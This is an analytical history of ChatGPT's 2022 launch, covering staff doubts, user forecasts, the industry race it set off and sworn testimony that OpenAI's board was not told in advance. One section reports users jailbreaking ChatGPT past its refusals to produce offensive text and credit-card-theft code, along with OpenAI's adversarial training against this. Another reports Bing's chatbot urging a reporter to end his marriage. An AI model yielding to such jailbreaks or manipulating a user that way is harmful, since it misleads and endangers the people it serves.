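The best-known doubt about ChatGPT came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) released in July, Mark Chen, by then the chief research officer, said that Sutskever had asked the model ten tough questions the night before the launch. Chen recalled that Sutskever found "maybe only" five of the answers acceptable, which left the company with "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch.

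Chen, an ordinary member of the technical staff in 2022, called this a "very famous story at OpenAI". He was speaking more than two and a half years later and may have heard it from others. He did not say what the questions were or whether Sutskever wanted to cancel the launch.

The test was probably meant to check quality rather than danger. Chen went straight on to ask whether the world would respond to the chatbot, and Turley, also on the podcast, described an internal argument about whether it was "good enough to launch". But bad answers to half of a set of hard questions are also a safety problem if users believe them, and Schulman had named false answers as his main worry.

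It is doubtful how open the decision still was. Altman had approved the launch two weeks earlier, and on the same day as Sutskever's test Brockman was telling staff not to expect much traction, according to Business Insider. He was talking as though the launch would happen. OpenAI could still have called it off cheaply, since it had announced nothing, but "a real decision" may make a last-minute wobble sound more formal than it was. (If Chen's story is right, it also means that Sutskever, who was a director, knew about the release beforehand.)

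The doubts arose partly because staff had already seen something better. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and that once OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the old one. Turley remembered that people also often asked whether two more weeks would produce a better model. He is glad OpenAI did not wait, because it got so much feedback from users.

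Brockman had another reason not to mind the flaws. He thought of ChatGPT as a way to get the infrastructure for serving language models "battle-tested" before GPT-4 came out, which required users but not brilliant answers. He said this in 2026, whereas the staff interviewed in early 2023 talked about learning from feedback, so it may have been his own view rather than a shared plan.

The team was still nervous on launch day. Kim told The Verge that they kept refreshing Twitter, expecting indifference or contempt, and worried that people would misuse the chatbot. Willison (2025) recalls that Altman warned in his announcement that there were "still a lot of limitations".

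### The faults that users found

Users soon found ways, known as jailbreaks, to get round ChatGPT's refusals. Heaven's examples of the worst things people got it to write include songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. Agarwal said that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals, but later in the interview said that users had to try "convoluted methods". Both may be true, since a convoluted method becomes easy to use once somebody posts it online.

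Critics also complained about false answers and bias. OpenAI had warned of all these problems in the launch post, and Leike insisted that the company had known jailbreaking was possible. Bias was easy to foresee after the InstructGPT tests.

OpenAI was less successful at predicting what people would care about. Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and that better decisions when collecting the training data could have reduced the problem. The launch post also contains no warning about cheating, though many schools quickly banned ChatGPT because of it. The kind of red teaming Leike described would not have caught this, because the testers were looking for bad outputs, not for competent essays that students could submit as their own.

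OpenAI staff went through the worst examples and discussed how to fix each one. Within weeks they began to release updates based on feedback about problems such as long-winded answers. Updates to improve factuality followed in January 2023, according to The Pragmatic Engineer (2023). OpenAI used adversarial training against jailbreaks, in which one chatbot writes prompts designed to trick another. The prompts that work go into the second chatbot's training data, in the hope that it learns to ignore them. OpenAI also added jailbreaks found by users to its training and testing data. Leike was optimistic that this would make jailbreaking much harder, but he was not sure that jailbreaking would ever go away.

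The row over ChatGPT's politics supports OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, which Leike also made to Heaven. The jailbreaks and false answers support it less well, because OpenAI already knew about those faults and learned from the public only how often they would come up and how much they would matter. It could have learned much of that from a smaller release, with a waiting list or a cap on users.

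### Who had a say

The staff barely mentioned Microsoft in their accounts. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure computers, but that does not show that Microsoft knew what was about to be released or when. Agarwal, Leike, Schulman and Fedus did not mention consulting Microsoft, nor did they mention the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body the two companies set up to review certain releases.

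The table includes OpenAI's executives as well, because they are the only people who clearly had the power to stop the launch.

| Group | Knew beforehand? | Asked for their views? | Could have stopped it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executives | Yes | Yes, in a long meeting; Sutskever reportedly also tested the model | Altman could; Murati probably could have delayed it |
| Product team | Yes | Yes, and they disagreed about timing | Schulman perhaps could have delayed it, but Altman could overrule him |
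| Alignment and policy staff | Leike and Agarwal did; some safety staff reportedly did not | Leike and Agarwal took part in the preparations; others not known | No formal veto known |
| Trust and safety | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Outside testers | They knew about the chatbot; whether they knew the date is not known | Yes, for feedback and red teaming | No sign that they could |
| Microsoft | Not known | Not known | Not known |

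## How large a launch did OpenAI expect, and what followed?

Most of OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to attract tens of thousands of users. It had a million within five days. Google declared an emergency, and Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine. Less than a year later, Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper that linked the launch to corner-cutting across the industry. The launch probably brought forward the rush to build chatbots by months rather than years, because OpenAI had a stronger model waiting and Google, by its own account, was not far behind.

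### The forecasts

Before the launch, employees guessed in a poll on the company's Slack how many users ChatGPT would have. Most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, according to The Verge. When somebody suggested a million, colleagues called that wildly optimistic.

Some employees started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to one employee cited in an Atlantic passage reposted by Willison (2023). OpenAI had reportedly provisioned its servers for the same number of users. Altman later said he had expected ChatGPT to be about a tenth as popular as it was.

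The poll and the betting pool conflict slightly, since somebody in the poll mentioned a million and nobody in the pool went above 100,000. They were probably separate events. The pool covered only the first week, while The Verge gives no time limit for the poll, so the same person could have thought a million possible eventually and still bet on far fewer in seven days. Or people may remember one event differently, as both accounts date from at least a year later.

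| Forecast | What it counted | Figure | One million users was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack poll, most guesses | Users, over an unstated period | 10,000–50,000 | 20 to 100 times as many |
| Betting pool, highest guess | Users in the first week | 100,000 | 10 times as many |
| Servers | Users OpenAI could handle | 100,000 | 10 times as many |
| Altman's later remark | Popularity in general | A tenth of the result | 10 times as many, if he meant the first days |

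The bets were further off than the table shows, because they covered seven days and ChatGPT reached its total in five. Engineers normally leave some room above the demand they expect, so the server figure suggests that they expected fewer than 100,000.

Altman's remark is the hardest to judge as a forecast because he made it after he knew the result and gave no number. If he meant a tenth of the users ChatGPT had in its first five days, he expected 100,000, the same as the highest bet. If he meant a tenth of the users it had two months later, he expected several million, far more than anyone else in the company did.

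### What the user figures count

The figure of one million came from a tweet by Brockman. He presumably meant people who had opened an account, since nobody could use the chatbot without one. It shows how many people tried ChatGPT but gives little indication of how many came back.

The figures for the end of January 2023 are much further apart. The Verge reported more than 30 million users two months after the launch. The better-known figure is 100 million monthly active users, meaning people who used the chatbot at least once in the month. Reuters reported that estimate, according to the linguistics paper *Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change?* (2025).

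These two numbers cannot both be right for the same date. Everybody who was active in January was also a user, so the total number of users must be at least as large as the number of active ones. Either the 30 million is out of date for the end of January or the 100 million is too high. Outsiders could not see OpenAI's accounts, and an estimate based on web traffic can count a person with a phone and a laptop twice. (Even the lower figure is 600 times the top of the usual range in the Slack poll, although that comparison is unfair if staff were guessing about the first few days.)

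The 100 million estimate is also the basis for calling ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer app in history. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* qualifies that claim with "purportedly", and there is good reason for caution. Pokémon GO, a 2016 mobile game, reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, according to AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*. ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users, even on the generous estimate. Downloads are a weaker measure than monthly active use, but the game's lead is large. Instagram, a more common comparison, took 854 days.

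OpenAI's own figures are firmer, but they came later. Altman announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the company's internal records, reports 700 million by July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults. The dispute about January 2023 therefore affects the claim that ChatGPT set a record, but not the conclusion that OpenAI badly underestimated demand.

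### The first days

Fedus told The Verge that the team held its ChatGPT launch meeting in a small room and that the release did not get a big reaction immediately. He remembered thinking, "Okay, cool. I guess it's out there now." He and his colleagues realised the next day that ChatGPT was big.

While they slept, users in Japan had overwhelmed the servers and crashed the site within hours of the launch. Kim recalled that the service's dashboards were "always red". Visitors often got a page with the message that ChatGPT was at capacity. The Stack's *Could OpenAI's new ChatGPT displace Google?* reported that OpenAI was already working to add capacity, and that many users were speculating about a threat to Google's search engine. The Stack thought this unlikely for the time being, partly because ChatGPT had no access to current information.

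The launch also coincided with NeurIPS, the year's largest gathering of AI researchers, where ChatGPT soon became the main topic of conversation. OpenAI does not seem to have planned the timing, which put the chatbot in front of the people best able to judge it and most likely to tell others about it.

### Why informed people guessed so low

OpenAI's staff were judging the model, which looked poor beside GPT-4 and was barely stronger than what developers could already use. Developers' use of that existing technology had not caused a sensation. In an interview that Willison quotes, Agarwal later said of such models that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world sometimes".

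The precedents were also discouraging. Facebook had just withdrawn Galactica, OpenAI's own chatbot demonstration at Microsoft's conference had attracted almost no attention, and most of the 50 friends and relatives who tried the prototype did not use it daily. Given this evidence, 50,000 was a reasonable guess. But none of the evidence concerned a general chatbot that worked tolerably well and that anyone could use for free in a browser. Such a product had no real precedent, so a sensible forecast needed a very wide range.

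People also spread ChatGPT by showing each other what it had written. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots. This makes demand hard to predict, because a small mistake about how many others each user brings in grows every day. For example, if 1,000 people try a chatbot on the first day and the number of users doubles daily, there will be 32,000 five days later. If it triples daily, there will be 243,000. Two people with similar opinions of a product could therefore make very different forecasts.

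Some of the staff correctly expected the technology to catch on. Schulman thought people would find ChatGPT intuitive and that it would gain a following, though not "this level of mainstream popularity". Altman wrote in his launch announcement that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think". Neither seems to have predicted a large number of users in the first week.

The early users may have been similar to the people OpenAI already knew. Chatterji and colleagues found that in the first few months, about 80% of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 the share had fallen to 48%. The early figure fits a product that spread first among people who work in or follow technology, whose tastes OpenAI should have understood fairly well. This is only indirect evidence, since occupations can't be inferred from names.

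The guesses in the Slack poll were a game, so it is fairer to criticize OpenAI for apparently making no serious plans in case they were wrong. One employee did raise the possibility of a million users, and even a 5% chance of that would have justified asking how the servers would cope and who would deal with abuse.

### The instruction not to call it a product launch

In November 2025, on ChatGPT's third anniversary, The Atlantic reported that OpenAI staff had been told not to frame the release as a product launch. The passage, which appears in Briefly, does not name who gave the instruction or explain why.

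The instruction fits the low forecasts, since "product launch" would have been misleading if the company expected 50,000 curious people to test an unfinished chatbot. The modest wording also offered some protection against the contempt Galactica had received. Critics had judged Galactica as a finished tool for scientists, and OpenAI's staff feared the same reaction.

The "research preview" label fits less well with the motive The Atlantic gives in the same passage, that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. A company cannot be first to market with something it does not consider to be on the market. Altman could still have wanted the public to use OpenAI's chatbot before a competitor's and not to expect much of it, which would have been a sensible way to take a risk. If so, the label was partly a choice about presentation, and it is weak evidence that the company saw nothing commercial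 in the release.

The wording may also have affected preparations inside OpenAI. Staff who are told that something is not a launch have less reason to ask for what a launch normally involves, such as extra moderators or a briefing for other teams. There is no evidence that anyone intended this effect. Whether low expectations also excused not telling the board is a separate question.

The launch had large effects despite its modest presentation. OpenAI came close to admitting this four months later in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company was worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would make AI developers race each other and lower their safety standards, so it recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to GPT-4's release would affect that risk. They thought that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had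 received. But OpenAI added that it had learned from "recent deployments", almost certainly meaning ChatGPT, that quiet publicity can have limited effect, particularly when a release makes new abilities easily accessible. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, without waiting the extra six months.

### Google and Microsoft

Google had done much of the research behind ChatGPT. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design that almost all large language models depend on, and people in the industry generally saw Google as the leader in AI research before the launch. After the launch, Google declared a "code red". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Google's search engine, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

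Google had its own chatbot but had not released it. Pichai said in a 2025 interview that the chatbot still had many problems and was not yet at a level where people "would've been okay with Google putting out that product". Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. It also created a fast track through its internal reviews, known as the "green lane", to release AI products faster.

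Pichai's account suggests that Google had been holding its chatbot to a certain standard. Google released a chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT, probably before it had fixed all of the problems. Some of the speed may have been harmless, since its review may have included plenty of unnecessary delay. Goldman reports that the problems persisted in the first Gemini model, released in December 2023, which produced historically inaccurate images that Google admitted had "missed the mark". Google's search summaries later included advice to eat glue and rocks. These mistakes came a year or more after ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of a long period of hurry than of the effect of one launch.

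Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. According to The Atlantic, it soon "went off the rails", urging a New York Times reporter to end his marriage and stay with it for good. This is the clearest example of a large company releasing a chatbot before it could control it. It is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence, because Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, had licences to its models and may well have been planning a chatbot for Bing anyway. ChatGPT's success at least gave Microsoft a reason to hurry, since it showed that people would ask a chatbot questions they used to type into a search engine.

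Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in 2024 that Google and Microsoft had put AI into everything "in a panicked race", without considering which products would benefit. Willison quotes the passage. Narayanan's complaint is about bad products rather than danger, but he was describing the same pressure. (In December 2025 the pressure reversed, and Altman declared a code red of his own after Google released Gemini 3.)

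### Anthropic's restraint and Toner's paper

Anthropic had kept Claude from the public for more than a year after training it. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasted this with the launch of ChatGPT. Toner co-wrote the paper in her job at CSET, not as a director of OpenAI.

The paper is mostly about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI, and much of it concerns military systems and democratic values. It explores the use of "costly signals", statements or actions that are more convincing because the sender would suffer for not keeping its word. The criticism of OpenAI comes in the last of three case studies, which covers companies that release language models.

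That case study praises OpenAI for publishing a system card, a long document about GPT-4's risks, alongside the model. It says researchers received the card well, but that it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. That release had created a sense of urgency in the big technology companies, and competitors had tried to speed up or get round their own safety and ethics reviews. According to the case study, this looked very similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

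They then describe Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. By waiting until another company had released something similar, Anthropic gave up revenue it could not get back. They write that this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The phrase reportedly angered Altman.

The paper qualified its criticism of ChatGPT. It said that the release "appeared" to cause the corner-cutting, and it acknowledged that OpenAI presumably tested ChatGPT less thoroughly because other customers were already using GPT-3.5. It did not claim that ChatGPT was itself very dangerous. It objected to the release's effect on everyone else, and Google's green lane and Pichai's later remarks both support that objection.

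The praise for Anthropic is less convincing, because nobody knew in 2022 that a chatbot would be so valuable. If Anthropic's staff expected as little demand as OpenAI's did, they would not have thought they were giving up very much. In hindsight, the decision set Anthropic back a great deal. It spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to Reuters's account in Inside Retail.

Holding Claude back was also a poor signal at the time, because a sacrifice can reassure competitors only if they know about it. According to Reuters, Anthropic explained only later that it had held Claude back for safety research. In November 2022, OpenAI heard a rumour of a chatbot, with no sign that its makers were in no hurry, and the rumour had the opposite effect from the one praised in the paper. Anthropic's restraint may have been entirely sincere, but it would have done more good if OpenAI had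 known about it.

### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI's defence is that the public and the company both needed experience with chatbots before more powerful ones arrived. Its *GPT-4 System Card* describes the company's approach as a balance between reducing risks, allowing useful applications and "learning from deployment". It also says that OpenAI applied lessons from earlier releases to GPT-4.

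There is some evidence that releasing ChatGPT helped OpenAI make GPT-4 more accurate. OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to train GPT-4 to make fewer things up. In the company's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented details when it was supposed to rely only on a text the user supplied. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* does not separate the effect of ChatGPT's data from the effect of a stronger underlying model, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain came from releasing the chatbot.

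The public may have learned more from the launch than OpenAI did. While the model was still fairly weak, schools discovered that students could use a chatbot to write essays, and users discovered that a fluent answer could be false. It was better to learn these things from GPT-3.5 than from GPT-4. This is the strongest part of OpenAI's case, and it does not depend on the company's account of its own training data.

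When OpenAI argues that releases help the public learn about AI, it tends to leave out that competitors learn from them too. In December 2022, competitors learned that a chatbot could attract a million people in five days. That encouraged them to release stronger systems sooner, which left everyone less time to use what they had learned from the launch. Anyone who defends the launch as a way to give society time has to subtract the time lost to this competition.

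### If OpenAI had not launched

Both arguments depend on how soon the public would have got a similar chatbot anyway. If another would have appeared in January, OpenAI deserves little blame for starting a race and little credit for giving people early experience. If it would have taken two years, OpenAI deserves a lot of both. Its defenders cannot consistently tell critics that the launch was inevitable and also claim it as a great public service.

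Pichai, the most direct witness, said that "in a different world" Google would probably have released its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". It is unclear which date he was counting from, since Google did release Bard a few months after ChatGPT. If he meant a few months after November 2022, ChatGPT barely changed Google's schedule. If he meant a few months after Bard's release, Google would otherwise have launched in the middle or second half of 2023.

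He was speaking almost three years later, and the chief executive of a company that came second has an obvious reason to say it was close. But he also made the unflattering admission that the chatbot had not been good enough. The second reading fits that admission better, because a company with an unfinished product and no competitor would probably have taken longer to release it than it did in an emergency.

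Anthropic was not about to launch, and Meta had just been embarrassed by Galactica. If most people in the field expected little from chatbots, as the low forecasts suggest, no company had a strong commercial reason to rush one out before another had shown how popular it could be. Based only on its rivals' plans, OpenAI might have been able to wait until well into 2023 and still launch first.

OpenAI's own plans suggest an earlier date. Its officials had considered releasing the chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 was already working. If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in November, it would most likely have launched a better version less than four months later. Some rivals would have been just as alarmed, perhaps more so, because they would have been further behind.

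A delay until March would still have given OpenAI more time to test the chatbot and prepare for abuse, and given Google time to fix some of the problems that Pichai described. But the public would have encountered GPT-4 without any practice on a weaker system. Neither effect is obviously larger, so it is difficult to argue that the November date did great harm or great good compared with March.

The case against how OpenAI launched ChatGPT is stronger than the case against when it did. Google was alarmed by a free service that was gaining hundreds of thousands of users a day. If OpenAI had limited access to 50,000 people, roughly the number its staff expected, it would still have had a thousand times as many testers as before and could have studied how they used the chatbot. Google would have heard how good the chatbot was but would not have seen proof of mass demand, so it might have taken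 longer to respond.

The belief that somebody else will launch anyway is also partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI hurried because it thought Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, and Google then hurried because OpenAI had. Anthropic, which had the best claim to have been first, was waiting. A company that treats a rival's launch as certain loses the chance to find out whether the rival would have waited too.

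## Was the board told in advance?

OpenAI's executives almost certainly did not tell the six non-employee directors about ChatGPT before releasing it. Three of the six, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis, have testified to this under oath, and no emails or minutes that contradict them seem to have surfaced. Some of the board did know, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors.

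Most of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit that went to trial in federal court in Oakland in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The ChatGPT launch was a side issue, but it helped Musk's lawyers argue that Altman was dishonest and that the nonprofit did not really control the company.

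### What Toner has said

Toner made the claim publicly on 28 May 2024, a year and a half after the launch, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that "the board was not informed in advance" and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024). When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it had said only that he was not "consistently candid" with the directors, and Toner was now giving the launch as an example.

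Toner accused Altman of making the board's job difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes "outright lying" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell interview*). She gave the ChatGPT launch as an example of withholding, and also said that he had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund and had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. She said Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any one incident, but after years of this, she and the other directors who dismissed him could not believe what he told them. So even Toner did not present the launch as damning by itself.

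She repeated the claim in a deposition, sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) dates the depositions to 2025, and the court unsealed parts of them some months before the trial. Musk's lawyers played the video of Toner's deposition to the jury on 6 May 2026.

Reporters who covered Toner's video testimony gave two versions of how she learned of ChatGPT's release. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), a series of live posts from the courtroom, reports that she said she saw screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives much the same account of that day's testimony. But Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under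 the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, reported that Toner first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

Taken literally, the two accounts can't both describe how Toner first heard of the launch. They are compatible if the employee's question reached her through the other director and she then saw the screenshots, or if the employee asked because screenshots were already circulating. The extracts from Toner's deposition that Heath published are about other disputes, so they don't show which came first. In both versions, she heard by accident and not from Altman.

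If the employee asked the question before 30 November, at least one non-employee director had some warning of the launch. The Twitter screenshots suggest it was later, because the public couldn't take screenshots of ChatGPT until it was released. Still, if one director heard from an employee, Toner's "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" is a little too broad. She can reliably say how she found out, but she presumably relied on the other directors to tell her how they did.

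Local News Matters (2026) attaches the complaint to "ChatGPT-4" instead. It reports that Toner was concerned after that release because the board "did not know about it beforehand" and because Microsoft had released a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. The reporter probably combined two complaints, one about ChatGPT and one about a later Microsoft test of GPT-4. Robertson and her colleagues connect Toner's remark about being used to an uninformed board directly with ChatGPT. Heath quotes Toner's testimony that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022, so the directors at least knew that model existed.

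Toner was not surprised that nobody had told her. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she testified, according to Robertson and colleagues. She said this had led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Her lack of surprise is evidence of her opinion of Altman, which other incidents may have shaped, but it doesn't show that he deliberately kept this launch from her.

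Toner has obvious reasons to portray Altman as secretive. She voted to dismiss him and lost her own seat when he came back. She also accuses him of lying to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, the paper that criticised the launch. But her account of ChatGPT does not flatter her either. By her telling, she had got used to hearing nothing, and she stayed for another year, which raises the question of why she had not insisted on hearing more. She has also told the same basic story both in public and under oath.

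### Zilis and the board meeting

Zilis testified in person on the day the jury watched Toner's deposition. She said the "entire board", herself included, had expressed "extreme concern" that this "whole massive thing" had gone ahead "without any semblance of board communication". According to Robertson and colleagues, this was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside OpenAI. The version that Slashdot reposted from Business Insider is milder, saying that the board "raised concern" about "that whole thing happening without any board communication".

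She also testified that the company had not discussed the broad release of ChatGPT with the nonprofit board, and that this came up in a board meeting, according to The Verge's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman that she raised with the board of OpenAI*. This probably means the directors complained at a meeting after the launch. The courtroom reports do not give the date of the meeting or Altman's answer. An answer given within weeks of the launch would be better evidence than his later statements.

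Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026) is less clear about the order of events, describing Zilis's testimony as a hint of turmoil while OpenAI "prepared for" the release. The longer quotation rules out fairly well the reading that the board knew about ChatGPT and objected in advance, because Zilis was complaining that it had happened without communication, and directors could not have complained about that before they knew of it. Her phrase "whole massive thing" also fits a conversation held once ChatGPT was popular, though she may have been describing it with hindsight.

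Zilis presumably used "entire board" to mean the non-employee directors, or most of them, since Altman was on the board himself. Even then, her description is stronger than Toner's. A director could be both unsurprised and extremely concerned, but Toner remembers the launch as typical of how Altman treated the board, while Zilis remembers it as the first thing that made her complain about him.

The board's later conduct does not suggest an emergency. The directors kept Altman as chief executive for another year, and Local News Matters reports that Zilis voted in 2023 for the contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. This suggests that whatever the directors said at the meeting had little immediate effect. It doesn't show that Zilis invented the concern, because directors can be angry about one decision and still approve a deal they think the company needs.

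Zilis's ties to Musk are the main reason to be careful with her evidence. She has four children with him and works at his company Neuralink. She was originally a plaintiff in the lawsuit, as Lopatto (2026) notes in *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, and Musk's lawyers represented her when she testified. OpenAI's lawyers presented messages in court that appeared to show Zilis keeping Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left the board, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Zilis testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with him after she became a director, but Lopatto, who watched her testify, did not believe her.

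Several of her answers differed from her deposition, and she now recalled messages she had previously said she could not remember. She said she had reviewed the documents many times since. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told her that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered, and the judge upheld an objection to the remark. Lopatto thought the recovered memories tended to help Musk's case.

The reported changes in her story concern Musk, mainly her messages to him in 2018 and a phone call with Altman before she resigned. None of the reports describes OpenAI's lawyers challenging her about ChatGPT. The lawyers may have had nothing to challenge her with, or may have preferred to spend their time on Musk's own plans to make OpenAI a for-profit company, which mattered far more to the case.

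Zilis does not seem to have had a personal grudge against Altman when the board removed him. She considered him a friend, and sent a text message at the time saying that she cared about him "as a person first and foremost". Her evidence on whether the company gave notice is believable because Toner and McCauley say the same. Her account of a board in uproar depends much more on her own word, since neither of them describes that meeting in the reported parts of their testimony.

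### McCauley's one-word answer

McCauley had served on the board since November 2018, longer than Toner or Zilis. The jury saw parts of her deposition on 7 May 2026. The clearest exchange about ChatGPT is in an extract that Heath published. A lawyer asked whether the incidents behind Altman's dismissal included his "failure to inform the board prior to ChatGPT's release", and McCauley answered "Yes."

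TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. She was agreeing to a lawyer's wording, and witnesses sometimes let an inaccurate detail in a question pass when the general point seems right. But she was under oath, the question was simple, and a director who had known about the launch would have had good reason to correct the lawyer.

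Her answer also gives some idea of how much the launch mattered to the directors. The launch was one of six incidents in the lawyer's list. Three others concerned safety reviews of GPT-4 and related products, and two concerned who should sit on the board. There is no sign that the directors would have dismissed Altman over ChatGPT alone, and they waited almost a year before they acted. The launch seems to have mattered more to them later, once they had other reasons to distrust him.

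McCauley testified that a lack of information worried her so much because the board's mandate was to oversee the for-profit company. She said the directors had little confidence that what they heard from the company allowed them to make informed decisions, and spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. These remarks are about Altman's conduct in general. They help explain why she might hold the ChatGPT launch against him, but they are not further evidence that he kept quiet about it.

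She shares Toner's main interest, since she also voted to dismiss Altman and left the board when he returned. The two are not independent witnesses either. They deliberated together in 2023 and co-wrote an article for The Economist in May 2024, so each has had plenty of chances to hear the other's version. Zilis is a better check on them in this respect, because she left the board before the dismissal and took no part in it. By 2026 all three had some reason to criticise Altman, though their reasons were not all the same.

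### What the directors did know

Toner, McCauley and Zilis are best understood as claiming that nobody told the board OpenAI was about to open ChatGPT to the public. Zilis specifically mentioned the "broad release". This claim is narrower than the headlines suggest, since none of the three is reported as saying that the directors had no idea OpenAI was working on chatbots. The company had already shown one in public, and the board had seen GPT-4 in summer 2022. According to Toner's deposition, the GPT-4 demonstration made Adam D'Angelo a more engaged director because the technology seemed to be advancing.

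Some people outside OpenAI may have known more about its plans than the directors did. Heath quotes a draft book by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, which says that Altman secretly demonstrated "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4" at a dinner at Bill Gates's home on 24 August 2022. This does not show that Microsoft knew about the November launch, which used GPT-3.5. The draft was in progress in 2023, after the name ChatGPT had become famous, so the description may reflect hindsight. But if it is roughly right, Altman was discussing a future chat product with OpenAI's main investor three months before the launch.

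The evidence for each of the nine directors is uneven:

| Director | Knew before the launch? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Yes | He approved the launch |
| Greg Brockman | Yes | He told staff the day before not to expect much |
| Ilya Sutskever | Almost certainly | He reportedly tested ChatGPT the night before |
| Helen Toner | No, by her account | Podcast and sworn deposition |
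| Tasha McCauley | No, by her account | Sworn deposition |
| Shivon Zilis | No, by her account | Sworn testimony in court |
| Adam D'Angelo | Probably not | Only the other directors' statements about "the board" |
| Reid Hoffman | Probably not | Only the other directors' statements about "the board" |
| Will Hurd | Probably not | Only the other directors' statements about "the board" |

D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd do not seem to have given public accounts. D'Angelo's would be the most valuable. He voted to dismiss Altman but was the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal to keep his seat, so he worked with both sides afterwards and has less reason than Toner or McCauley to attack Altman. Hoffman is the most likely of the outside directors to have known about the launch in advance, because he also sat on Microsoft's board and might have heard something there, but nothing in the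 testimony suggests that he did.

Toner and McCauley blame Altman, which is reasonable, since he was chief executive and had approved the launch. But Brockman and Sutskever also knew about it and could have told the other directors. In 2023 Sutskever gave the non-employee directors a document that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. According to the Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript, he had already been discussing the subject with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and one or all of them had asked him for supporting screenshots. If Sutskever did test ChatGPT the night before its release, he could not fairly blame Altman alone for keeping it from the other directors.

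It is not clear why Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all kept quiet. They expected a small, quiet trial and may simply not have thought of it as something to tell the board. They also had some grounds for being careful with sensitive plans. Altman and Brockman had known since July 2022 that Musk was the father of Zilis's children. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection, a rival AI company, and in October 2022 Sutskever wrote in an exchange with Altman and Brockman that he "felt betrayed" by it. But Altman was still willing to trust the directors with other plans, such as releasing a smaller model, which he emailed them about that October.

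The October email is also a reason to believe the former directors. It shows that Altman sometimes wrote to the board about releases, and that such messages could come out in the lawsuit. If he had sent a similar email about ChatGPT, OpenAI's lawyers could have used it to contradict three hostile witnesses, but none of the trial reports mentions one. He could have told somebody by phone, or the lawyers may have thought the point too minor to pursue, but the lack of any reported email is still some evidence that the board wasn't told.

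### How Taylor and Altman replied

Bret Taylor, by then the chairman of OpenAI's board, responded to Toner in a statement to the podcast in May 2024, saying the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He cited an independent review of Altman's dismissal by the law firm WilmerHale, which he said had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman to come back.

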